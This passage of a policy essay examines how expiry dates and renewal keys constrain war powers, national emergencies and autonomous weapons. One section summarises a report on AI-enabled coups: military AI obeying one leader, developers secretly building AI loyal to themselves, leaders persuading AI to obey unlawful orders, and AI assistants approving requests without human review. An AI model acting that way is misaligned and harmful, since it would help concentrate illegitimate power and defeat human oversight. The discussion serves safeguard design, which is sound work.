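If that argument is right, the 1973 Resolution hardly limits a war that a president fights with long-range weapons against an enemy who can't shoot back, and its time limit applies less as drones improve. The Resolution is partly about the danger to US troops, but it also covers the decision to start a war, which is just as serious when only people on the other side can be killed.

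The Senate voted 51 to 48 against a resolution to end the strikes in October 2025, and the House rejected one in December. Democrats were trying again on the first anniversary of the strikes, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Ranking Members Meeks, Smith, Himes, and Thompson Introduce War Powers Resolution* (2026).

### Iran and the second clock

In the 2026 war with Iran, President Trump conceded that the time limit had started to run. In his letter to Congress of 1 May, he acknowledged that hostilities had begun on 28 February but argued that they had ended with the ceasefire of 7 April, leaving none to terminate.

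US forces were blockading Iranian ports at the time. On 19 April they fired on an Iranian-flagged ship to disable its engine, and Iranian forces reportedly attacked them more than ten times in the first two days of an operation to protect merchant ships, which began on 4 May. Anderson points out that the Resolution does not require an exchange of fire, only that hostilities be clearly imminent, and Trump was repeatedly threatening to resume the war. At the Brookings discussion, the former State Department lawyer Brian Finucane said that the Supreme Court treated a blockade as an act of war during the Civil War.

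The administration's argument is hard to reconcile with the text, but it was not new. FCNL (2026) describes how presidents of both parties have treated attacks on the same enemy, sometimes days apart, as separate events that each begin and end quickly. The Biden administration did this with its strikes on Iran-backed militias in Iraq and Syria, though those strikes were easier to present as separate events than a war interrupted by a ceasefire.

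On 30 April Defense Secretary Hegseth told senators that the 60-day clock "pauses or stops in a ceasefire", according to the Office of Senator Kelly's *Letter to OLC* (2026). Pausing and stopping lead to different deadlines. By the April ceasefire, 36 of the 60 days had passed. US strikes resumed on 7 July, after Iranian attacks on commercial ships, so a paused clock would have run for the remaining 24 days and expired on 31 July. But Trump sent a new report dated 10 July, which gave the administration another 60 days, according to *Trump notifies Congress of new war against Iran* (O'Brien, Shane and Satter, 2026). On that reading, the deadline was in early September. A munition has the same fault if its countdown restarts after a reboot, although a president can choose when to restart the clock.

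By 8 May, eight attempts in Congress to end the war had failed, one of them in the House by a single vote. The deadline did affect at least one senator, the Republican Susan Collins, who switched sides on 30 April and said she did so because continuing past 60 days was unlawful. On 23 June the Senate joined the House in passing a concurrent resolution, by 50 votes to 48. It was the first under the 1973 law to direct a president to end an unauthorised war, according to DeCamp's *In Historic First, Congress Passes Concurrent War Powers Resolution* (2026). The White House said it had "no significance", according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026). Two weeks later the bombing resumed. In July the House approved another resolution, but the Senate rejected a similar one, according to Newsday's *House again OKs resolution seeking to halt military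 action in Iran* (2026).

The administration was still pursuing the war in late November, more than two months after the second deadline. Democrats had just won both chambers, but Anderson's *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* (2026) explains that they would lack the votes to override a veto.

Courts might eventually enforce the deadline. Judges have dismissed earlier lawsuits over it without deciding whether the president had broken the law. Several suggested that they might step in if Congress as a whole, not just a few members, clearly opposed the president. A concurrent resolution could help prove that opposition, even if it does not bind the president. Service members sent to the war would probably have the best claim to standing. But the Pentagon could end their case by reassigning them, and a professional soldier may not want to sue a commander.

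Anderson thinks the clock still works as a soft constraint, because presidents adjust their operations so they can claim to comply, and because they need Congress to pay for a long war. The administration was expected to ask for nearly $100 billion for this one. Anderson's view has some support, since officials took care to call the May naval operation temporary, defensive and separate from the war. But there is clearer evidence that the clock changed how officials described the fighting than that it changed the fighting itself. The first ceasefire came more than three weeks before the deadline, and none of these accounts suggests that the clock caused it.

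### Authorisations with and without an end date

The 60-day limit does not apply to a war that Congress has authorised. That authority lasts as long as the authorisation allows, and most authorisations have no end date.

A week after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush signed a law authorising force against those responsible and anyone who had harboured them. The law has no expiry date or geographic limit, and it is still in effect. Presidents have since applied it to groups that did not exist in 2001, such as al-Shabaab in Somalia.

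According to PolicyRisk, the 1991 and 2002 authorisations for war against Iraq ended on 18 December 2025, when Trump signed a defence bill that repealed both. By then, Iraqi troops had been out of Kuwait for 34 years and Saddam Hussein had been out of power for 22. The first Trump administration had cited the 2002 law in 2020 to justify killing an Iranian general, Qassem Soleimani, in a drone strike. The House voted to repeal that law in 2021 and the Senate in 2023, but before 2025 they had never both done so in the same Congress. An expiry date would have ended the law without requiring the two chambers to agree.

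In 2015 Obama proposed an authorisation to use force against the Islamic State group that would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed it. Congress never voted on the proposal. A bipartisan Senate proposal of 2018 would have required the president to recommend every four years whether to keep, change or repeal the authority, but the authority would have continued if Congress did nothing.

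Supporters of these expiry dates, which lawyers call sunset clauses, argue that they make legislators vote on a war they might prefer to ignore and let a new Congress judge a war it did not start. Opponents object that the enemy will know from an end date how long to hold out, and that legislators will routinely renew the authority because they don't want to abandon troops in the field.

One objection is that time limits are routinely renewed, and the other is that the enemy can use them to predict when the war will end. These objections partly cancel out, because the enemy learns little from a date that is routinely extended. An enemy can more easily wait out a munition with a four-hour limit, because nothing can extend its authority in flight. The signalling objection is strongest when support for the war is already weak, but the enemy can also learn about weak support from newspapers.

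### German mandates

Germany's constitutional court ruled in 1994 that the government needs approval from parliament, the Bundestag, before sending troops on an armed mission abroad. Under a 2005 law, the government must state the mission's purpose, area, duration, cost and maximum number of soldiers. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but can't amend it, and it can withdraw its approval at any time. Most mandates last up to a year.

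If the government requests an extension before a mandate expires, the mandate stays valid for a short, fixed period while the Bundestag considers the request. This prevents a crowded parliamentary calendar from ending a mission by accident. Because the period is fixed, the government cannot keep a mission going by delaying the vote.

German troops stayed in Afghanistan for almost 20 years under mandates that the Bundestag kept renewing. The troop ceiling rose from 1,200 in 2001 to 5,350 in 2010 and later fell, so the votes accompanied changes in the mission, but they never ended it. The last soldiers left in June 2021, after the United States had decided to withdraw and seven months before the final mandate was due to expire.

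In the first three decades after the court's ruling, the Bundestag did not refuse any government request. Ministers may have avoided asking for missions they expected it to reject, so this record probably understates parliament's influence. Another explanation is that a German government normally has a majority in the Bundestag, so the same parties extend the authority and use it.

### Security Council mandates

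Any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a decision, so whether a mandate expires by default is unusually important. One permanent member can block the renewal of a mandate that has an end date, and can keep a mandate without one in force even if the others want to end it.

In November 1990 the Council authorised "all necessary means" to drive Iraq out of Kuwait and set no end date. In March 2003 the United States and Britain cited that resolution as part of their legal case for invading Iraq. Many other governments rejected this reading, but either country could have vetoed an attempt to repeal the resolution. The Council's 2011 authorisation for Libya had no end date either, but the Council was able to end it that October, after Muammar Gaddafi's death, because by then no permanent member objected.

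Most peacekeeping missions have end dates, but the Security Council usually extends them. It sent a mission to Cyprus in 1964 for three months, and the mission is still there. The mission in southern Lebanon began in 1978 with a six-month mandate. In August 2025 the Council extended that mandate to the end of 2026 and called the extension final.

Some missions did end because a renewal failed. Russia vetoed an extension of the observer mission in Georgia in 2009, a year after its war there. In February 1999 China vetoed an extension of a force in Macedonia, shortly after Macedonia had recognised Taiwan. The force watched the border with Kosovo, and NATO began bombing Yugoslavia less than a month after the veto. Because the mandate needed renewal, a country with an unrelated complaint could end a mission that 13 of the Council's 15 members had voted to keep.

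### Whether expiry leads to review

Too few war authorisations have had end dates to provide much useful statistical evidence, so the best evidence comes from other laws. Between 1976 and the early 1980s, 36 American states adopted laws under which public agencies would close unless the legislature renewed them. Richard Kearney's survey, published in 1990, found that 12 of these states had since repealed or suspended their laws. Reviewing the agencies took a great deal of time and money, and few important ones closed. Texas kept its system and gave the reviews to a commission with its own staff. The commission's work has led to the abolition of dozens of agencies, though many of their functions moved elsewhere.

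The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, an anti-terrorism law, set 16 surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. After a short extension, Congress made 14 of them permanent. It kept renewing the power to collect business records, which the government was secretly using to gather Americans' phone records in bulk. Edward Snowden revealed this in 2013. The power was next due to expire in 2015, which forced Congress to make a decision, and it ended the bulk collection.

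The earlier renewals had not brought the programme to public attention, because most legislators did not know enough to ask about it. Once they knew, the expiry date gave opponents leverage, since the power would lapse if they blocked a vote. An end date seems to produce a real review when somebody has the information and staff to conduct one. Without these, legislators still have to vote, but they may spend only an afternoon on it.

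### Limits that ended operations on time

Congress has had more success by cutting off funds on a fixed date. In 1973 it barred funds for combat in Cambodia, Laos and Vietnam after 15 August, and the bombing of Cambodia stopped that day. After 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu in October 1993, Congress barred most spending on operations in Somalia after 31 March 1994, and US combat troops left a few days before that date.

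| Limit | What sets the end | If nobody acts | Who can extend it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War Powers clock | 60 days of "hostilities" | Operation should end | Congress, but the president interprets the term | Operations continued past it in Kosovo, Libya and Iran |
| 2001 authorisation | Nothing | Authority continues | No extension needed | Still in force |
| German mandates | Date | Authority ends | Parliament, where the government has a majority | Almost always renewed |
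| UN peacekeeping mandates | Date | Authority ends | Security Council, if nobody vetoes | Usually renewed, sometimes blocked |
| Funding for Cambodia and Somalia | Date | Money ends | Congress | Ended on time |

A president's lawyers have much less room to interpret a date than the word "hostilities". Under the funding limits, inaction also meant that the operation would lose its funding, and the president could not extend the limits alone. Germany's mandates formally have the same features, but the government's own parliamentary majority decides whether to extend them. The Security Council's members are more independent, which helps explain why some of its missions ended against the wishes of those running them.

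Finucane and Bridgeman (2026), in *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One*, favour reform bills that would build a funding limit into the War Powers Resolution. Money for unauthorised operations would stop automatically, without a vote, after 20 days for defensive action and at once for anything else. They argue that even 20 days is generous, because 30 of the nearly 40 reported operations that presidents described as defensive or as rescues ended within a day or two. Spending past the cut-off would break a separate law against using money that Congress has not granted.

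The bills would still depend on someone deciding that hostilities had begun, so they also define the term. A president could dispute that definition too, but officials who sign payments might be less willing to rely on a doubtful reading if they could be breaking the law themselves.

Cambodia and Somalia are also weaker precedents than they look, because neither tested a funding limit against a president determined to keep fighting. Nixon had vetoed an immediate cut-off and then accepted 15 August as a compromise, and Clinton had announced the March withdrawal date before Congress wrote it into law.

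## Do the limits bind the commander who sets and renews them?

An expiry time stops a weapon from acting on an old order, but it doesn't bind a commander who can freely renew the authority. If renewal takes one click, a one-hour limit renewed 99 times permits the same attacks as a 100-hour limit. Having to renew reminds a commander to reconsider but doesn't hinder one who intends to continue.

### Three threats

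Delegated engagement authority can go wrong in three ways. Events can overtake a well-meant order, a subordinate can exceed the authority given, or a leader can use the weapons unlawfully, perhaps to seize power. The same limit may work against one of these and do nothing against another:

| Limit | Well-meant order overtaken by events | Subordinate exceeding authority | Leader acting unlawfully |
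|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry time | Works if it runs out before the attack | Works if only a superior can extend it | The leader extends it |
| Geofence | Helps only if the change concerns a place outside it | Works if only a superior can edit it | The leader redraws it |
| Target-class restriction | Rarely helps, since a tank still looks like a tank | Prevents attacks on unlisted types | The leader changes the list |
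| Go-ahead signal | Works once the signals stop | Works if a superior sends the signals | The leader sends the signals |

A well-meaning commander wants the limit to work, so it needs a reliable timer but no lock. A lock is needed when a superior sets a limit that a subordinate may want to get round. Suppose a brigade gives an artillery battery 20 loitering munitions for one sector, and the battery's commander wants to hit a village just outside it. The boundary will prevent this only if the brigade alone can edit it, and even then the commander may find another weapon. The brigade also has to answer quickly whenever the front moves and the battery needs a new boundary for good reasons.

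A national leader has no superior who could enforce limits on the leader's use of force. The Pentagon's directive does little to restrain a leader because it judges a weapon's limits against the commander's intentions. For example, the drone that crashed in Zaporizhzhia was limited to a petrol station because its senders wanted to hit one. Limits restrain a leader only if someone outside the leader's control holds part of the authority, and the authority ends unless that person acts. The War Powers time limit falls short because presidents interpret for themselves when it applies. Another American law leaves renewal entirely to the president.

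### Emergencies that expire every year

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets the president declare a national emergency but does not define one. A declaration unlocks powers in 123 provisions of law, according to Good Authority's *How Congress is pushing back against Trump’s unprecedented use of emergency powers*. The emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. Congress wanted to stop emergencies from lingering because a Senate committee that set out to study one from 1950 had found four still in force.

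Fifty years later there are far more national emergencies. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026, including at least 44 that presidents have renewed and nobody has since ended. The oldest dates from 14 November 1979, ten days after Iranian students took American diplomats hostage in Tehran. Lawfare's *Emergencies Without End* counted 38 renewals of it by November 2017, so the renewal of 3 November 2026 is the 47th. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026) says that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and that agreements from January 1981 are still being implemented. It does not mention that the United States had gone to war with Iran eight months earlier.

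Repeated renewal can be reasonable. The 1979 emergency is part of the legal basis for sanctions on Iran, and presidents could consider carefully each autumn whether to renew it and decide to do so 47 times. Presidents have also ended about 30 emergencies, including those over Burundi and Zimbabwe, though they moved several into newer declarations. Four more, including one for the 2009 flu pandemic, seem to have lapsed because nobody renewed them. Automatic expiry therefore removes some authority that nobody wants any more, much as a dead battery disables a forgotten mine.

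An expiry date is much weaker against a president who wants to keep the power. A second Iran emergency, declared in 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal came late, but presidents have kept renewing it since. A late renewal would not have worked on a munition that its timer had already disarmed.

Congress was supposed to provide the outside check. Under the Act, each chamber "shall meet" every six months to consider a vote on ending each emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) found that a Senate committee reviewed the Iran emergency twice in 1980, under a chairman who had helped shape the law. It found no public record of Congress discussing an end to any emergency between then and 2005.

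By February 2025, members of Congress had introduced 16 resolutions to end an emergency, and one had become law. President Biden signed it in April 2023, ending the COVID-19 emergency about a month before he had planned to. President Trump vetoed two resolutions in 2019 against his emergency at the Mexican border, and Congress did not come close to the two-thirds vote needed to override either veto. Congress could originally end an emergency without the president's signature, but it lost that power in the 1983 *Chadha* ruling.

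The House has also suspended its own fast-track procedure several times. One suspension blocked a vote on the emergency behind Trump's tariffs on Canadian goods until February 2026, when it expired and the House voted 219 to 211 to end the emergency. The resolution went to a Senate committee the next day, and CongressDocket's *H.J.Res. 72* (2025) records no later action. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein in Trump's Canada Tariffs* explains that such House votes achieve little because the president will veto the resolution, so members of his party who dislike the policy see no point in angering the White House.

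*One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) recounts that the Supreme Court struck down Trump's worldwide tariffs in February because the emergency law did not authorise them. On 24 March he renewed the emergency behind those tariffs anyway. The expiry date had not limited how long the authority lasted, but judges outside the president's control had limited what it covered. However, Diamond notes that courts often refuse to review whether an emergency exists at all, and some powers require nothing beyond the declaration.

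Goitein (2025) argues in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* that earlier presidents used emergency powers with restraint, and that Trump broke with this in 2019 by declaring an emergency to get around Congress. According to Good Authority, presidents had left nearly 70% of the powers unused in more than 40 years. If so, the restraint came mostly from the habits of the people in office, and the next president can drop those habits.

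Some members of Congress want emergencies to end, rather than continue, by default. The ARTICLE ONE Act, first introduced in 2019, would end an emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it, and would require approval for each yearly renewal. The Federation of American Scientists (2019) reported that the Congressional Budget Office expected Congress to approve most declarations anyway, though they might be fewer or shorter. Outside approval can become routine, but requiring it may still discourage requests that would fail.

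The bill exempts emergencies that serve only as a basis for foreign sanctions, because Congress does not want responsibility for more than 30 sanctions programmes. The 1979 Iran emergency would therefore probably have continued. A second key-holder, here Congress, must also be willing to review renewals. The latest version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), would restrict presidents from redeclaring an emergency that Congress has failed to approve, which closes an obvious way round the limit. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10132* (2026) lists another bill on congressional approval of emergencies, from August, which is still in committee.

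### Locks the commander cannot open alone

Engineers could build comparable locks into weapons. Each has its own weak point:

| Design | Who could override it | Delay in war | How one insider could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed maximum duration in hardware | The manufacturer or a skilled workshop | None until the limit | Launch another weapon |
| Renewal key held by a second authority | Whoever appoints the key-holder | The time it takes to reach the key-holder | Control or copy both keys |
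| Physical return for renewal | The ground crew | The flight home and back | Command the base |
| Area limit the user cannot edit | The office that approves the maps | Hours or days when the front moves | Control that office |
| Tamper-evident record | Not applicable, since it stops nothing | Almost none | Control every copy |

A timer circuit that nobody can reprogram limits how long each weapon can operate, but not how many the commander can launch. A commander with 500 munitions that last four hours each could keep one in the air for 83 days by launching them one after another. Limiting the commander would require a single-use arming code for every munition from a second authority, which might issue 50 a week.

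Who holds the second key matters more than how well engineers protect it. Around 1960, British crews operated American Thor nuclear missiles in eastern England. Launching a missile required a British officer's key, and arming its warhead required an American officer's key. The officers answered to different governments, so neither government could use the missiles alone. If both officers serve in the same army, requiring two keys protects against a rogue officer, but their common superior can order both officers to turn their keys.

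A leader who can dismiss key-holders can keep replacing them until one agrees. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered the attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, the deputy also refused, and the next official in line carried out the order the same evening. If one official in five would comply with an unlawful order, a leader would need five attempts on average to find one.

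The people who operate a lock may also weaken it to save time. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote that Strategic Air Command had set the unlock codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that they would not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. Whether or not it happened, the temptation is real, because an officer may worry every day about being too slow but never encounter the misuse that the code is supposed to prevent.

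If a drone must return to base for renewal, several people have to refuel, reload and release it, and any of them can object. But the return flight leaves less time to search. If the target area is 90 minutes from base, a drone with four hours of fuel can search for one hour if it must fly home and two and a half if it need not. The method doesn't suit a munition that destroys itself in its first attack, although a crew still has to launch the next one.

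An area limit that users cannot edit lasts only as long as whoever can edit it keeps it in place. In January 2025 the drone maker DJI replaced the no-fly zones built into its drones in the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss. A military version could be built to accept only maps digitally signed by an office outside the operating unit. That would stop the battery in the earlier example, but not a leader who commands the office.

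In a tamper-evident record, each entry includes a short code computed from the previous entry, so changing an old entry makes the later codes wrong. Someone who controls the whole record can still delete it or recompute every code, so outsiders need copies. An attack munition destroys its own memory, so the launch station must record the order before the flight. Such a record may deter a subordinate who expects a trial, but it is much less of a deterrent to a leader who will appoint the judges if the plan succeeds.

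### If a leader no longer needs soldiers

Ordinary soldiers have long been a check on leaders, because even a dictator needs many of them to cooperate and they sometimes refuse unlawful orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that military AI could remove this check. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too. If AI systems replaced soldiers and obeyed a single person, that person could seize power without persuading anyone.

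A leader would have a respectable reason to ask that a military system obey them, since a head of state is often also the formal head of the armed forces. The designers might build the system to follow both the law and the leader without deciding which comes first, and in a crisis the army might deploy it before anyone had decided. The system would not need to replace the whole army to make a coup possible, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

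Secrecy may be just as important as obedience. Suppose that each person who has to know about a plot has a 1% chance of refusing or warning someone. The chance that nobody does is about 0.7% with 500 soldiers and about 90% with ten drone operators. Soldiers influence one another, so the true difference is probably smaller, but fewer participants still means fewer chances for the plot to come out.

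Forethought was writing about AI far more advanced than the systems of April 2025, deployed widely in place of people. Current strike drones don't fit that description, because people have to transport, arm and launch them, and a drone that can destroy a parliament building can't occupy it or arrest its members. The need for people's cooperation has also often failed to prevent coups. By Forethought's figure, there were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and enough people cooperated in each for it to succeed.

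That record is a reason to consider Forethought's proposal that AI systems should refuse unlawful orders. A well-designed system might refuse more reliably than a frightened conscript. But Forethought expects armies to be reluctant to adopt this, because current military AI follows instructions and its operators make the legal judgments. A leader might also use AI to write legal arguments that persuade the system to obey.

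Forethought's other proposals come closer to a renewal key. It says no one person should control enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders should pass through several officials or need approval from several senior ones, perhaps with a veto for judges. Armies should build their systems with AI from more than one developer, in case one has secretly made its AI loyal to itself. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. It still expects them to help, partly because removing them would alarm other powerful people, and partly because some leaders would attempt a coup only if it were easy.

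### Does renewal give people a chance to refuse?

Requiring a person to renew a weapon's authority could restore some of the ability to refuse orders that automation removes. An official who wants to stop an unlawful attack could let the authority expire by claiming to be ill, delaying or staying out of reach. This is much less dangerous for the official than open disobedience or sabotage, which would be the only options if the authority had no expiry time.

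A missed renewal may also encourage other people to resist. Forethought notes that coups often succeed by making success seem inevitable. If officers see that the drones have stopped because somebody withheld a key, they learn that at least one person with power is resisting.

But a key-holder sees less than a soldier does. A soldier ordered to fire on a crowd can see that the people are unarmed, while a key-holder in an office may see only a request to extend authority for a numbered area. If the key-holder normally approves 300 such requests a month, an unlawful one will look like the others. Showing the key-holder a map and the type of target, and requiring a new decision whenever either changes, would help. If an AI assistant that answered to the leader approved requests on the key-holder's behalf, the key-holder would have no chance to notice an unlawful request and refuse it.

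### Delay and a target for the enemy

Officers would object that an outside key slows an army down and gives the enemy a target. If a judge in the capital has to approve every renewal, a missile strike on the courthouse or a cut cable could disarm the whole force. Eisenhower gave commanders advance authority because he feared that nobody could reach the president during an attack, and judges would be no easier to reach.

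Keys that last longer reduce this problem, but they also give a leader more time to misuse the weapons after a renewal is refused. Suppose a parliamentary committee renews the army's authority every day at noon, each time for the next seven days. If an attack cuts the committee off, the army can fight on for six to seven days. If the committee instead refuses to renew because the leader has turned the weapons on parliament, the leader also has six to seven days, and a coup may take only one day.

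More key-holders can help with both problems. Suppose each is out of reach 10% of the time and would approve an unlawful order with a 20% chance, independently of the others. Suppose also that every key-holder who can be reached approves a lawful order, and that a leader planning an unlawful one waits until all of them are within reach:

| Approvals needed | Chance that a lawful order fails to get them | Chance that an unlawful order gets them |
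|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 2 of 2 | 19% | 4% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% |

Requiring approval from three of five key-holders blocks unlawful orders nearly as well as requiring it from both of two, and holds up far fewer lawful ones. But a single strike can kill all five if they work in one building, and they may all approve an unlawful order if they belong to the same party. The advantage depends on spreading them across different places and institutions, which makes them harder to consult quickly.

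A boundary could allow different rules at home and abroad. Weapons could operate abroad on seven-day keys but need a new approval for any attack inside the country, where a leader would have to use them to seize power. This would hardly restrict the United States, which rarely fights on its own soil, but it would greatly restrict Ukraine, which does most of its fighting at home. Finland or Poland would also need their weapons on their own territory in the first hours of an invasion.
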